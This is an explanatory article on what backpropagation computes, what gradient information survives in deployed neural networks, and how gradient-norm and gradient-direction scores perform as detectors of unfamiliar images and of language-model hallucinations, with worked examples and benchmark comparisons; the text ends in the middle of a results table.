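# Reading gradients in deployed neural networks

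## What does backpropagation compute, and what remains of it in a deployed model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through a long series of small corrections. Each correction is based on a gradient, which lists how fast the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the gradient. After training, the network normally runs with fixed weights and without computing gradients. A gradient would still be of interest then, because it describes how the output depends on the network's internal parts, which might help to tell a sound answer from a faulty one or to find out what an internal value does. Whether anyone can obtain a gradient from a deployed network depends on what backpropagation needs as input and how much of that is still available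 after training.

### One step of training

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes it to the next layer. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They depend on the input, whereas the weights stay the same from one input to the next. The computation from input to output is called the forward pass. At its end, a classifier produces a probability for each class. A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), so it produces a probability for each token that could come next.

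Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training large language models, divides a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step that changes the weights. The backward pass starts from a single number. In training, this number is the loss, which measures how far the output fell short of the correct answer. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.36 if that probability is 0.7, and 2.30 if it is 0.1.

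The backward pass starts from the loss and goes through the layers in reverse. Given the effect on the loss of every number leaving a layer, the chain rule uses multiplication to find the effect of every number entering the layer and every weight inside it. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, treats this as one case of a general two-phase method, which first evaluates a function and then carries derivatives back from a chosen output. Going backward saves computation because there is only one loss, while there may be billions of weights, and a single pass from the loss reaches all of them.

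The sweep produces gradients of two kinds. An activation gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if an activation changed, for this one input. A parameter gradient gives the same rate for a weight. In both cases the number covers more than the next step of the computation: as *The Reversible Residual Network* (2017) defines it, it is the effect of an infinitesimal change on the final cost, with every indirect effect through later parts of the network included. Training needs the activation gradients only as stepping stones. The parameter gradients are what changes the weights, and Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the standard form of that change as

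$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w}$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $b$ is the number of examples in a small batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

### The gradient of the last layer

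For the final layer of a classifier one can derive the gradient in a few lines, and the result shows exactly which ingredients go into it. Let $h$ be the list of activations that enters the layer and $W$ the layer's weights. The layer computes one score per class, $z = Wh$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Write the correct label as a list $y$ that has a 1 at the correct class and 0 everywhere else. If the correct class is $k$, the loss is

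$$L = -\log p_k = -z_k + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to one score $z_c$. The second term gives $p_c$. The first gives $-1$ when $c$ is the correct class and nothing otherwise. So the gradient with respect to the scores is simply $p - y$, predicted minus correct. The weight $W_{cd}$ multiplies the activation $h_d$ and feeds only the score $z_c$, which means that a small change in the weight moves that score by $h_d$ times as much. Hence

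$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p-y)\,h^{\mathsf T}$$

This is a table with one row per class and one column per activation, and each entry is a prediction error times an activation. (For a batch of examples one takes the average of these tables, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, does in its code.)

Take $h = (2, 0, 1)$ and $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, with class 1 correct. Then $y = (1, 0, 0)$, the error $p - y$ is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, and the gradient is

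$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0 & -0.3\\ 0.4 & 0 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The negative entries in the first row mean that larger weights there would raise the score of class 1 and lower the loss. The middle column is zero because the second activation was zero, so the weights in that column had no influence on the output. The absolute values of the entries sum to 1.8, which is the sum of the absolute errors (0.6) times the sum of the absolute activations (3). A large total can therefore come from a bad prediction or from large activations, and the total alone is not enough to tell which. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 shifts the three scores by 0.15, −0.10 and −0.05, and raises the probability of class 1 from 0.70 to about 0.75.

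The activation gradient at the same place is $W^{\mathsf T}(p-y)$. Suppose the middle column of $W$ is $(1, 0, -1)$. (Any values would give the same $p$, because the second activation is zero.) The gradient for the second activation is then $1 \times (-0.3) + 0 \times 0.2 + (-1) \times 0.1 = -0.4$, even though every weight that this activation feeds in the last layer has a gradient of zero.

Deeper layers follow the same pattern. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for any weight matrix in a language model, the gradient from a single token is the layer's input on the forward pass times an error vector that reaches the layer's output on the backward pass. The gradient for a prompt of $n$ tokens is the sum of $n$ such products. The paper likens the error vector to a hidden state of the backward pass. At the top of the model, this vector is the $p - y$ derived above.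 Further down, it is the result of propagating $p - y$ back through the later layers. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) separates out one more piece, the Jacobian, which here means the matrix of first-order effects that a layer's values have on the network's final scores.

A parameter gradient anywhere in the network has three ingredients: the layer's input, the Jacobian, and $p - y$. The forward pass computes the input and, given the weights, determines the Jacobian without computing it. It also supplies $p$, but not the label $y$. *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting* (2023), a paper on training with noisy labels, calls the terms from $p$ and $y$ the "label free part" and the "label dependent part". In the worked example, the label-free part has the rows $(1.4, 0, 0.7)$, $(0.4, 0, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0, 0.1)$, and anyone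 who can see inside the running model can compute it. The full gradient is obtained by subtracting $h = (2, 0, 1)$ from one of these rows. The label determines which row, so without it there are three possible gradients.

Comparing gradients also requires labels. A common way to compare two gradients is to multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, proves that for last-layer gradients this sum equals the similarity of the two examples' activations times the similarity of their errors. The activation similarity can be computed without labels, but the error similarity requires the labels of both examples.

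### What a deployed model keeps

During training, the data includes the label. For a language model, the label is the next token in the text. In deployment, users ask questions because they do not have the answers, and nothing marks the tokens the model generates as right or wrong. Without a label, there is no loss for the ordinary backward pass to differentiate.

A deployed model also lacks most of what training holds in memory. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates the memory needs of a language model with 13 billion weights. Training might take 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the state of the optimizer (the program that applies the updates) and around 2.5 TB for activations. In use, the same model needs 26 GB for a single copy of the weights and a negligible amount for activations, and it stores no gradients or optimizer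 state.

Training has to store more activations than inference because the formula for a layer's gradient includes the layer's input, which must be kept until the backward pass reaches that layer. A forward pass that only has to produce an output can discard each activation once the next layers have used it, as *Backprop with Approximate Activations for Memory-efficient Network Training* (2019) points out. One large exception in language models is the attention mechanism's keys and values for earlier tokens, which are stored so that the whole text doesn't have to be processed again for every new token. In the 13-billion-weight example, this store grows to 6.7 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens, but it holds only part of what a backward pass would need.

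Software for running deployed models often turns off the recording needed to compute gradients. In PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, values that a model produces under the *inference_mode* setting cannot enter any later computation that the library records for gradients. The setting saves computing resources, but gradients can still be computed. Someone who holds the weights can run the same input again with recording switched on, and will then have everything needed for backpropagation except the label.

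The optimizer state is the closest thing to a record of past gradients that training maintains. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two numbers per weight, which Hugging Face lists as momentum and variance. These are running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. A model can answer questions without either.

The individual gradients of training cannot be recovered from the final weights, although the weights in a sense contain them all, since every step added one. Under the simple update rule, the final weights are the starting weights minus the learning rate times the sum of all the batch gradients, and many different sequences of gradients give the same sum. A weight that began at 0.5 and ended at 0.8 may have risen by 0.1 and then 0.2, or risen by 0.5 and then fallen by 0.2, and real training runs have far more than two steps. Each batch gradient is itself an average, so the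 contributions of single examples are lost too. An optimizer like Adam also rescales every step, so the total is no longer a sum of the plain gradients. Thudi and colleagues add that entirely separate datasets can lead to practically identical weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) treats the final weights as a function of the starting weights and the sequence of training data. In linear regression with enough data, every starting point leads to nearly the same final weights, so they cannot be used to determine where training began or what route it took. Large networks can reach many different final weights depending on where they start, but this dependence does not by itself provide a method for recovering the training steps.

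The gradient for a known training example can be recomputed with the final weights, but it will differ from the one computed at step $t$, which depended on the weights at that step. In the worked example, a single update reduces the absolute sum for the same input and label from 1.8 to about 1.5. Recovering the original gradients requires records from training, because the final weights alone are not enough. Thudi and colleagues describe a log of intermediate weights, batches and settings that lets a second party repeat each training step, and so recover its gradients, up to small numerical differences between machines.

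### States and sensitivities

The second activation in the worked example had the value 0 and a gradient of −0.4. The 0 is a state that the network computed and the last layer took as input, so it partly determined the output. The −0.4 is a sensitivity that an outside observer calculated after choosing the loss for class 1 as the quantity of interest. The forward pass neither computes nor uses it.

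The gradient depends on which number the observer chooses to differentiate. Choosing another number may change every sensitivity, even though the network's computation is the same. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for examining language models, defines gradient scores for any single number calculated from the output, such as a loss, one class's score or the margin between two scores. It applies the same definition to inputs, activations and weights. The weights, the input and the chosen number together determine the gradient, so it contains no further fact about the network, though it may make a fact easier to see.

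A sensitivity is also local, meaning that it describes the effect of a very small change. Zhang and colleagues warn that the effects of larger changes can differ from it. In the worked example, the gradient implies that raising the second activation from 0 to 1 should cut the loss by 0.4, but making the change and running softmax again cuts it by about 0.24. The survey therefore recommends using gradients to narrow down the candidates, then altering those parts of the network directly and observing the result.

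There are four ways to obtain gradients for reading a deployed model. An observer can run a new backward pass for each input, which takes extra computation and uses a stand-in target, a label or reply that replaces the unknown correct answer. Someone with labelled examples can average gradients over them in advance and keep the average for later inputs. A developer can save gradients, or summaries of them, during training. Finally, some models compute gradients as part of their normal operation.

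## What does a gradient measure when the correct answer is unknown?

To compute a gradient for an image classifier's prediction $p$ without a label, an observer has to choose a substitute target $t$. The easiest choice is the class the model ranks highest. The observer can also treat the label as a random draw from $p$, compute a result for each possible class, and average the results with weights $p$. A third option is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $C$ classes probability $1/C$. When a target spreads over several classes, cross-entropy is the average of the one-class losses weighted by $t$, and its gradient with respect to the scores is $p - t$, just as it is $p - y$ with a real label.

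A gradient has as many entries as there are weights, so most detectors shrink it to a single number, called a norm. The usual one is the sum of the absolute values, written $\|\cdot\|_1$. For the last layer it is again the total size of the activations times the total size of the error:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\right\|_1=\sum_{c,d}|p_c-t_c|\,|h_d|=\|h\|_1\,\|p-t\|_1$$

In the worked example $h = (2, 0, 1)$, so $\|h\|_1 = 3$, and $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. Suppose a different image gives activations of the same total size but a less decided prediction, $p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$. The norms are then:

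| Stand-in target | Image with $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ | Image with $p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| The model's top label | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Each label in turn, norms averaged with weights $p$ | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Uniform distribution | 2.2 | 0.4 |

The less certain image has the larger gradient when the target is the top label, but by far the smaller one when the target is uniform. This is because of the factor $\|p - t\|_1$. For a single label $k$, it equals $2(1 - p_k)$, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident in $k$. For the uniform target, it is the distance from the uniform distribution, which grows with confidence. The network and the two images are the same in every row, so the size of a gradient can't be interpreted without knowing the loss.

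### Gradients as a measure of re-learning

Most research on these norms aims to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. For example, a classifier for handwritten digits will assign a digit to a photograph of a cat, and a detector should flag that answer as worthless. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input above a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

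In *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) used the network's top label as the target. They reasoned that if this label were correct and the gradient were still large, the network would need major re-learning to accommodate it. They called this quantity "re-learning-stress" and interpreted it as uncertainty. To test it, they trained ten small convolutional networks (a standard design for images) on handwritten digits and computed gradients over all the layers.

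A single gradient norm did about as well as the output probabilities, but no better. For separating correct from incorrect digit predictions, the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and the highest probability both had an AUROC of 0.978. For separating digits from letters, the AUROC was 0.873 for the norm, 0.876 for the highest probability, and 0.884 for entropy, which measures how evenly the prediction is spread. On random noise, the gap widened to 0.911 for the norm against 0.935 for entropy. Some overlap between the norm and the probabilities is expected because the loss here is minus the logarithm of the highest probability.

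Oberdiek and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the gradient measures from every layer, together with entropy. When trained only on digits, this detector scored 0.806 on a mix of five kinds of unfamiliar image, well below the 0.960 that entropy scored alone. With 200 training examples each of uniform noise, photographs and foreign characters, it scored 0.966. The gain over entropy is small, and the detector had already been trained on three of the five kinds of test image.

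*GIT* (Lust and Condurache, 2023) varies the top-label target. It compares the class predicted for the original image with the output for a filtered copy, such as a smoothed one, so the gradient reflects how far the two disagree. A trained detector then takes the gradient's norm at each layer as input. In detecting a residual network's errors on small photographs, the method had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.803 for an earlier gradient method that used only smoothing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.815 and 0.811. The comparison includes no score based only on the output probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the same filtering would have worked without gradients.

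Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, argued that unfamiliar inputs should give larger gradients. They used a "confounding label" as the target, which has a 1 for every class and so could not be right for any image. The network would only have to learn to connect features it already has with this label if the image were familiar, but it would also have to learn new features if the image were unfamiliar, so the gradient should be larger.

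They also use binary cross-entropy instead of ordinary cross-entropy. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and passes each score $z_c$ through the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With a target of 1 for each of the $C$ classes, the derivative with respect to $z_c$ is $(\sigma(z_c) - 1)/C$. The error is therefore large for a class with a low score, whatever the other scores are.

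In a preliminary experiment, Lee and AlRegib trained a network on the MNIST handwritten digits and measured gradients for MNIST and four other image collections. The class averages were much larger for the other collections than for MNIST, and the separation was clearer in some layers than in others. The loss values overlapped. These results fit their expectation, although digits are easy to tell from photographs.

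The main results come from a different procedure, which computes the squared Euclidean norm of the gradient for each group of weights and trains a small classifier on these norms, using examples from both the familiar and the unfamiliar collection. With CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as the familiar set, the classifier's AUROC was 0.998 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The strongest competing method, which measures how far activations lie from the average of each training class, scored 0.971. On another photograph collection, the gradient classifier scored 0.932 and the competing method 0.997. Because the classifier was trained on samples from the collection it had to detect, these results show that gradients separate two known collections, but not that a large gradient by itself marks an image as unfamiliar.

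In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) kept the confounding labels and extended the tests to images that an attacker has altered to cause errors. The gradient is meant to measure the network's missing knowledge, which they called its "purview", the additional capacity it would need to handle inputs that differ from its training data. However, a gradient describes an infinitesimal change in the weights, and a network can lower its loss on one image without learning any feature that would help with other images.

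### GradNorm and the opposite claim

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed a score called GradNorm and claimed that *familiar* inputs have the larger gradients. Their target is the uniform distribution $u$, and their loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

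$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c - \log C$$

The last term is constant, so it drops out on differentiation, and what remains is cross-entropy with a uniform target. Its gradient with respect to the score $z_c$ is $p_c - 1/C$. Multiplying by the activations and adding up the absolute values gives

$$S_{\mathrm{GradNorm}} = \|h\|_1 \sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|p_c - \frac{1}{C}\right|$$

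GradNorm is the size of $h$ times the distance of $p$ from uniform. For the first image in the table, it is $3 \times 0.733 = 2.2$. An ordinary forward pass produces both factors, so anyone who can read $h$ and $p$ can compute GradNorm exactly without a backward pass.

This claim and Lee and AlRegib's opposite finding could both be right about the same image, because the two papers use different losses. Suppose an unfamiliar image gave every class a score of −5. Then $\sigma(-5)$ is about 0.007, so the all-ones target would produce an error close to its maximum for every class. The softmax probabilities would all be equal, so the GradNorm score would be zero. Huang and colleagues' own result also reversed when they replaced the uniform target with the top label. Familiar images then had the smaller gradients, and the two groups overlapped much more.

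The main test used a network trained on ImageNet and four collections of pictures from other categories: plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures. GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.793 for the highest probability and 0.827 for a score called energy, $\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$. Each factor of GradNorm was weaker alone, at 0.747 for the size of $h$ and 0.817 for the distance from uniform, so the product combines two useful pieces of information. GradNorm was less useful in bigger models. In a separate comparison of sizes, tripling the width of the same 101-layer network lowered the AUROC from 0.846 to 0.789.

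### Scores with the gradient taken out

If GradNorm is a product of two forward-pass quantities, its success might not depend on gradients. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility. They took ready-made classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and gave each one 10,000 test images from its own dataset and 10,000 from each of the other two, making six pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. They compared seven gradient scores, each computed once over all weights and once over the last layer, and two scores that use only the output probabilities.

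One of the gradient scores was new. ExGrad computes the gradient norm for every possible label and averages the norms with the weights $p$, as in the middle row of the table above. Since the norm for label $k$ in the last layer is $2(1-p_k)\|h\|_1$, the average is

$$S_{\mathrm{ExGrad}} = 2\,\|h\|_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k(1-p_k)$$

ExGrad also reduces to the size of $h$ times a function of $p$. Here the function of $p$ is largest when the model is undecided.

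Igoe and colleagues repeated the comparison on the ImageNet benchmark that Huang, Geng and Li had used, with the same network, and added scores that multiply the size of $h$ by other functions of the output. The average AUROCs were as follows, with all gradients taken in the last layer:

| Score | Six small-image pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.694 |
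| Highest probability | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Distance of $p$ from uniform | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Size of $h$ times energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small images, dropping $\|h\|_1$ from GradNorm raised the average from 0.906 to 0.935. This is decent evidence that the gradient was unnecessary, but not much evidence that the output-only score is better, because the difference is only 0.03 over six pairs and these scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.09 across pairs.

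On ImageNet the size of $h$ did help. Multiplying energy by it gave 0.879 and beat GradNorm on all four unfamiliar collections. Igoe and colleagues then tried twelve ways of measuring the size of $h$ with each of four output scores, and the best combination reached 0.917. They acknowledge that this number is "not exactly fair" because they chose the combination by its results on the test data. The 0.879 result doesn't have that problem, and it is enough to show that a score without gradients can match GradNorm or do slightly better.

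The paper doesn't explain ExGrad's collapse on ImageNet, but the two formulas suggest a reason. On that benchmark, familiar images tend to have larger activations and more confident predictions. Both raise GradNorm, but in ExGrad confidence lowers the score while large activations raise it. Two of the small-image pairs fit this inference. For the CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, including the size of $h$ raised the result for GradNorm's output factor from 0.948 to 0.995 and lowered ExGrad's from 0.944 to 0.919. For the SVHN network with MNIST digits, it lowered GradNorm's from 0.811 to 0.735 and raised ExGrad's from 0.813 to 0.840. Other pairs fit less clearly, and the MNIST network did worse with the size of $h$ in either formula. Large activations are therefore not a reliable sign of a familiar image.

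Igoe and colleagues also reversed ExGrad's output factor, using $1 - \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$ so that confidence and activation size would affect the score in the same direction. The product of this factor and $\|h\|_1$ still had an AUROC of only 0.748 on ImageNet. On each of the four collections, the product's AUROC is within about half a point (on a scale of 100) of what Huang, Geng and Li reported for the size of $h$ alone, so the output factor seems to have had almost no influence on the ranking. This is surprising given the formula as printed, because the factor ranges from nearly 0 to 1 when there are 1,000 classes.

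### Do the deeper layers add anything?

Igoe and colleagues also wanted to test the re-learning explanation directly. They call it the feature-extraction hypothesis. Most of a deep network extracts features, so if an unfamiliar image requires new features, there should be evidence in the gradients of the deeper layers. Ordinary gradient scores test this poorly because a network can fit a stand-in target for one image by changing its output for that image alone, without learning anything general.

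Igoe and colleagues therefore designed a score named BatchGrad. It adds the losses of correctly labelled training images, one from each class, to the loss of the test image, so that a good fit would require a real mapping from images to classes. If the hypothesis were right, gradients over the whole network should detect unfamiliar images better than gradients of the last layer. The average AUROC was 0.787 for the whole network and 0.925 for the last layer, and they concluded that the hypothesis does not explain why gradient scores work.

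The results for individual pairs make this conclusion less secure. On the CIFAR-10 network, the whole-network score was at chance for both unfamiliar collections (0.505 and 0.502), while the last-layer score was 0.920 and 0.921. On the other four pairs, the averages were nearly identical, at 0.929 for the whole network and 0.928 for the last layer, so the gap comes almost entirely from the CIFAR-10 network. Whole-network ExGrad scored 0.921 and 0.918 on that network, which suggests that the problem is how BatchGrad combines the examples there, not a lack of information in the deeper gradients.

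Last-layer BatchGrad is also nearly the same detector as last-layer ExGrad, with AUROCs that differ by about 0.01 at most on any pair. A likely reason is that a trained network already fits its training images well, so the added losses have gradients close to zero and barely change the score. If so, BatchGrad was hardly a stronger test of feature learning than ExGrad. The data support only the narrower conclusion that extending gradients from the last layer to the whole network brought little or no benefit in these experiments.

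### A score that should always be zero

The lowest entries in the small-image comparison belong to a score that averages the gradients themselves before taking the norm, again with the weights $p$. This average is exactly zero for every image and every set of weights:

$$\sum_k p_k\,\nabla \log p_k = \sum_k p_k\,\frac{\nabla p_k}{p_k} = \nabla\sum_k p_k = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The worked example shows the cancellation. The errors for the three possible labels are $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$, $(0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$ and $(0.7, 0.2, -0.9)$, and with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 they add up to $(0, 0, 0)$. ExGrad avoids this because it takes the norm of each gradient first, and norms cannot cancel. (Squares do not cancel either, and averaging them leads to the Fisher information, which matters for uncertainty estimates built from training records.)

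A score that is zero for all images cannot rank them, so its AUROC should be 0.5. Igoe and colleagues report 0.725 for the whole network and 0.741 for the last layer, without comment. Chance cannot explain these values. With 10,000 images on each side, random scores would give an AUROC within about 0.01 of 0.5, and all twelve results for individual pairs lie between 0.595 and 0.839. The number their program computed must therefore have varied systematically with the image.

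The paper does not explain how this happens, so any explanation is inference. One possible cause is rounding. Computers commonly store these values to about seven digits, so terms that should cancel leave a tiny remainder, and larger terms leave larger remainders. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even remainders near one ten-millionth could carry information about the size of $h$ and the spread of $p$. Another possibility is that the program averaged over a handful of randomly drawn labels, which would make the cancellation incomplete.

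A third possibility is that it differentiated the weights $p_k$ as well as the logarithms. This would give the gradient of $\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, the negative entropy of the prediction. That gradient is generally not zero, but it vanishes both when the model puts all the probability on one answer and when it spreads the probability equally over all of them, so it would make a mediocre detector, like the one in the table. Whatever the cause, the AUROC of 0.73 is not evidence about the gradient that the formula describes.

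### How far the reduction reaches

The proof that GradNorm needs no gradient covers the weights of a linear last layer and nothing else. Take a fully connected layer further back, with input $a$. By the pattern that holds throughout the network, its gradient for one image is an error vector $\delta$ times $a$, so the norm still splits into two factors:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W'}\right\|_1 = \|a\|_1\,\|\delta\|_1, \qquad \delta = J^{\mathsf T}(p-t)$$

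$W'$ is the layer's weight matrix and $J$ is the Jacobian from the layer's output to the final scores. Two images can have the same $p$ and the same size of $h$ but different Jacobians, so those two quantities no longer determine the norm. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so their gradient is a sum of such products and no longer splits into two factors. Deeper gradients could therefore give a detector information that is missing from the last layer's output and the size of its input.

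Huang, Geng and Li tested GradNorm on ImageNet using gradients from different layers. The AUROC was 0.764 for the first block of layers, 0.851 for the fourth (final) block, 0.811 for all the weights together, and 0.863 for the last layer alone. Users of the method have followed that result. Two recent comparisons of detectors, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) and *DAVIS* (2026), describe GradNorm as typically using the last layer's weights, which is the case where the gradient is redundant.

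Adding up absolute values is a crude way to use a gradient, since it discards the direction. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, use the direction instead. Their detector needs no target at all, because it differentiates the model's highest class score in place of a loss. It works in these steps:

1. Before deployment, compute the gradient of the highest score for labelled training images and average the gradients within each class.
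2. Find the main directions in which these class averages differ from one another.
3. For a new image, compute the same gradient and subtract the overall average.
4. Measure what fraction of the result's length lies along the main directions, and flag the image if the fraction is low.

The method is based on the idea that in well-trained networks, images from one class tend to have similar gradients, so the gradients of familiar images lie close to a small set of directions. It can use the weights of any layer, and Seleznova and colleagues found that the best choice differs between models. For the last layer, the gradient of the highest score $z_c$ is $h$ in row $c$ and zeros elsewhere, so it again contains only information from the forward pass, while the gradient for an earlier layer also depends on the Jacobian.

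The GradPCA paper compared its method with other detectors on six benchmarks, including several that use only activations or outputs, and tested every method on the same publicly available networks. GradPCA had the best average score and was among the top three on almost every benchmark. Methods that compare an image with stored training data, such as GradPCA and nearest-neighbour search on activations, tended to do well on networks with broad prior training. Scores based on confidence or unusual activation patterns were more competitive on networks trained only on the task in question. This is the best evidence among the recent detectors that deeper gradients are useful, but it compares whole methods. To isolate the contribution of the gradients, one would have to run the same class-average analysis on activations from the same layers.

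*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) also differentiates the highest score, but with respect to the activations that enter the last layer. It sets the 5 percent of activations with the largest gradients to zero, estimates the new scores, and computes the energy from them. The idea is that false high confidence often depends on a few activations. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.980, against 0.972 for the best competitor, which uses only the forward pass. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it was 0.936 against 0.925. Inference took about twice as long as with the highest probability alone.

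When the last layer is linear, $z_c = \sum_d W_{cd}h_d$, and the gradient of $z_c$ with respect to $h$ is row $c$ of the weight matrix. This row is the same for every image that the model assigns to class $c$, so a program can look it up without a backward pass. The improvement on such networks would come from deleting the activations with the largest weights. In the ImageNet comparison, Gu and colleagues report identical AUROCs and standard deviations on a residual network and a quite different network for six of the ten competing methods, on all four test collections. Separate measurements would not match exactly, so at least one set of baselines is wrong, and the reported advantage on ImageNet is hard to trust.

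*TriScore* (2026) combines several component scores, one of which divides by the squared norm of a gradient at the network's features. A raw gradient norm means little on its own because its scale varies between networks. In the paper's diagnostics, the median norm on familiar images was 0.20 for one network and 5.81 for another. The method therefore uses familiar data to rescale each component before combining them. We can infer little about the gradient component from the performance of the combined score.

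Outside classification, there may be no list of classes to choose a target from. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) studies models that search for documents by turning them into vectors. It uses a contrastive loss, which is lower when the model places matching items closer together than mismatched ones, and it samples the items to compare. The gradient norm therefore depends on both the document and how the observer samples.

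Detectors can also use deeper layers without computing gradients. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) read the activations of intermediate layers, which they choose with an entropy-based rule that needs no unfamiliar examples. They report improvements over the best earlier training-free methods of up to 10 percent when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, and over 7 percent when they were similar.

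## Can gradients detect a language model's errors and harmful requests?

For an image classifier, an observer can take the stand-in target from the model's fixed list of classes. A language model answers in free text, so the observer has to supply some text for the loss. This text can be the model's own answer or a fixed reply used for every question. The gradient for a fixed reply does not depend on what the model wrote, which limits what the gradient can measure.

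### How Grad Detect works

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses fixed replies to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The method also predicts abstention, when a model declines to answer. It applies to transformers, the design behind most current language models. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer contains a small network called an MLP. The MLP's last weight matrix, the down-projection, turns its internal activations into the vector that it adds to the residual stream.

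The method has five steps:

1. Give the model a question $x$ followed by a fixed reply $r$, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", as if the model had started its answer that way.
2. Compute the loss on the tokens of the reply alone:

$$L(x,r) = -\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

3. Run a backward pass and keep the gradient of the down-projection weights in each layer.
4. Compare each layer's gradient with reference gradients. These are averages over labelled questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or did not answer. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
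5. Pass the similarities, layer by layer, to a small transformer trained to predict the outcome.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a gradient, so Grad Detect relies on direction, whereas most of the image detectors relied on size. For the last layer, however, the method runs into the same redundancy as GradNorm. With a reply of one token, only the position that predicts the reply contributes to the gradient there, which is then a single product $\delta a^{\mathsf T}$ of the error vector and the layer's input. Multiplying it entry by entry with a reference averaged over $n$ labelled questions, and adding up, gives

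$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\delta\cdot\delta_i)(a\cdot a_i)$$

Cosine similarity is this number divided by the lengths of the two gradients. The vector $a$ consists of activations, and $\delta$ can be calculated from the predicted probabilities, the chosen reply and the few fixed operations after the layer. The forward pass that produces the first token of the model's real answer supplies everything needed. In earlier layers, $\delta$ also depends on all the later layers, and attention spreads the error over many token positions, so a backward pass is the practical way to compute it.

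### Results and internal consistency

Kamat, Blake and Werness tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion weights on four sets of questions: TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (science exams), PopQA (obscure people and things) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite popular misconceptions). The models always chose the most probable next token, and another language model checked their answers against the correct ones. The researchers then balanced the classes, so guessing would be right half the time in a two-way task.

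Grad Detect separated correct from incorrect answers with 71 to 78% accuracy and predicted abstention with 94 to 99% accuracy. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for correctness compared with other methods as follows:

| Method | What it uses | AUROC across the eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.52–0.57 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the answer's tokens were | 0.57–0.63 |
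| Self-consistency | Agreement among 5 sampled answers | 0.61–0.68 |
| Activation probe | Activations of the last layer | 0.69–0.77 |
| Confidence | Highest output probability | 0.73–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings among 10 sampled answers | 0.74–0.81 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | Gradients | 0.80–0.85 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | Gradients | 0.81–0.86 |

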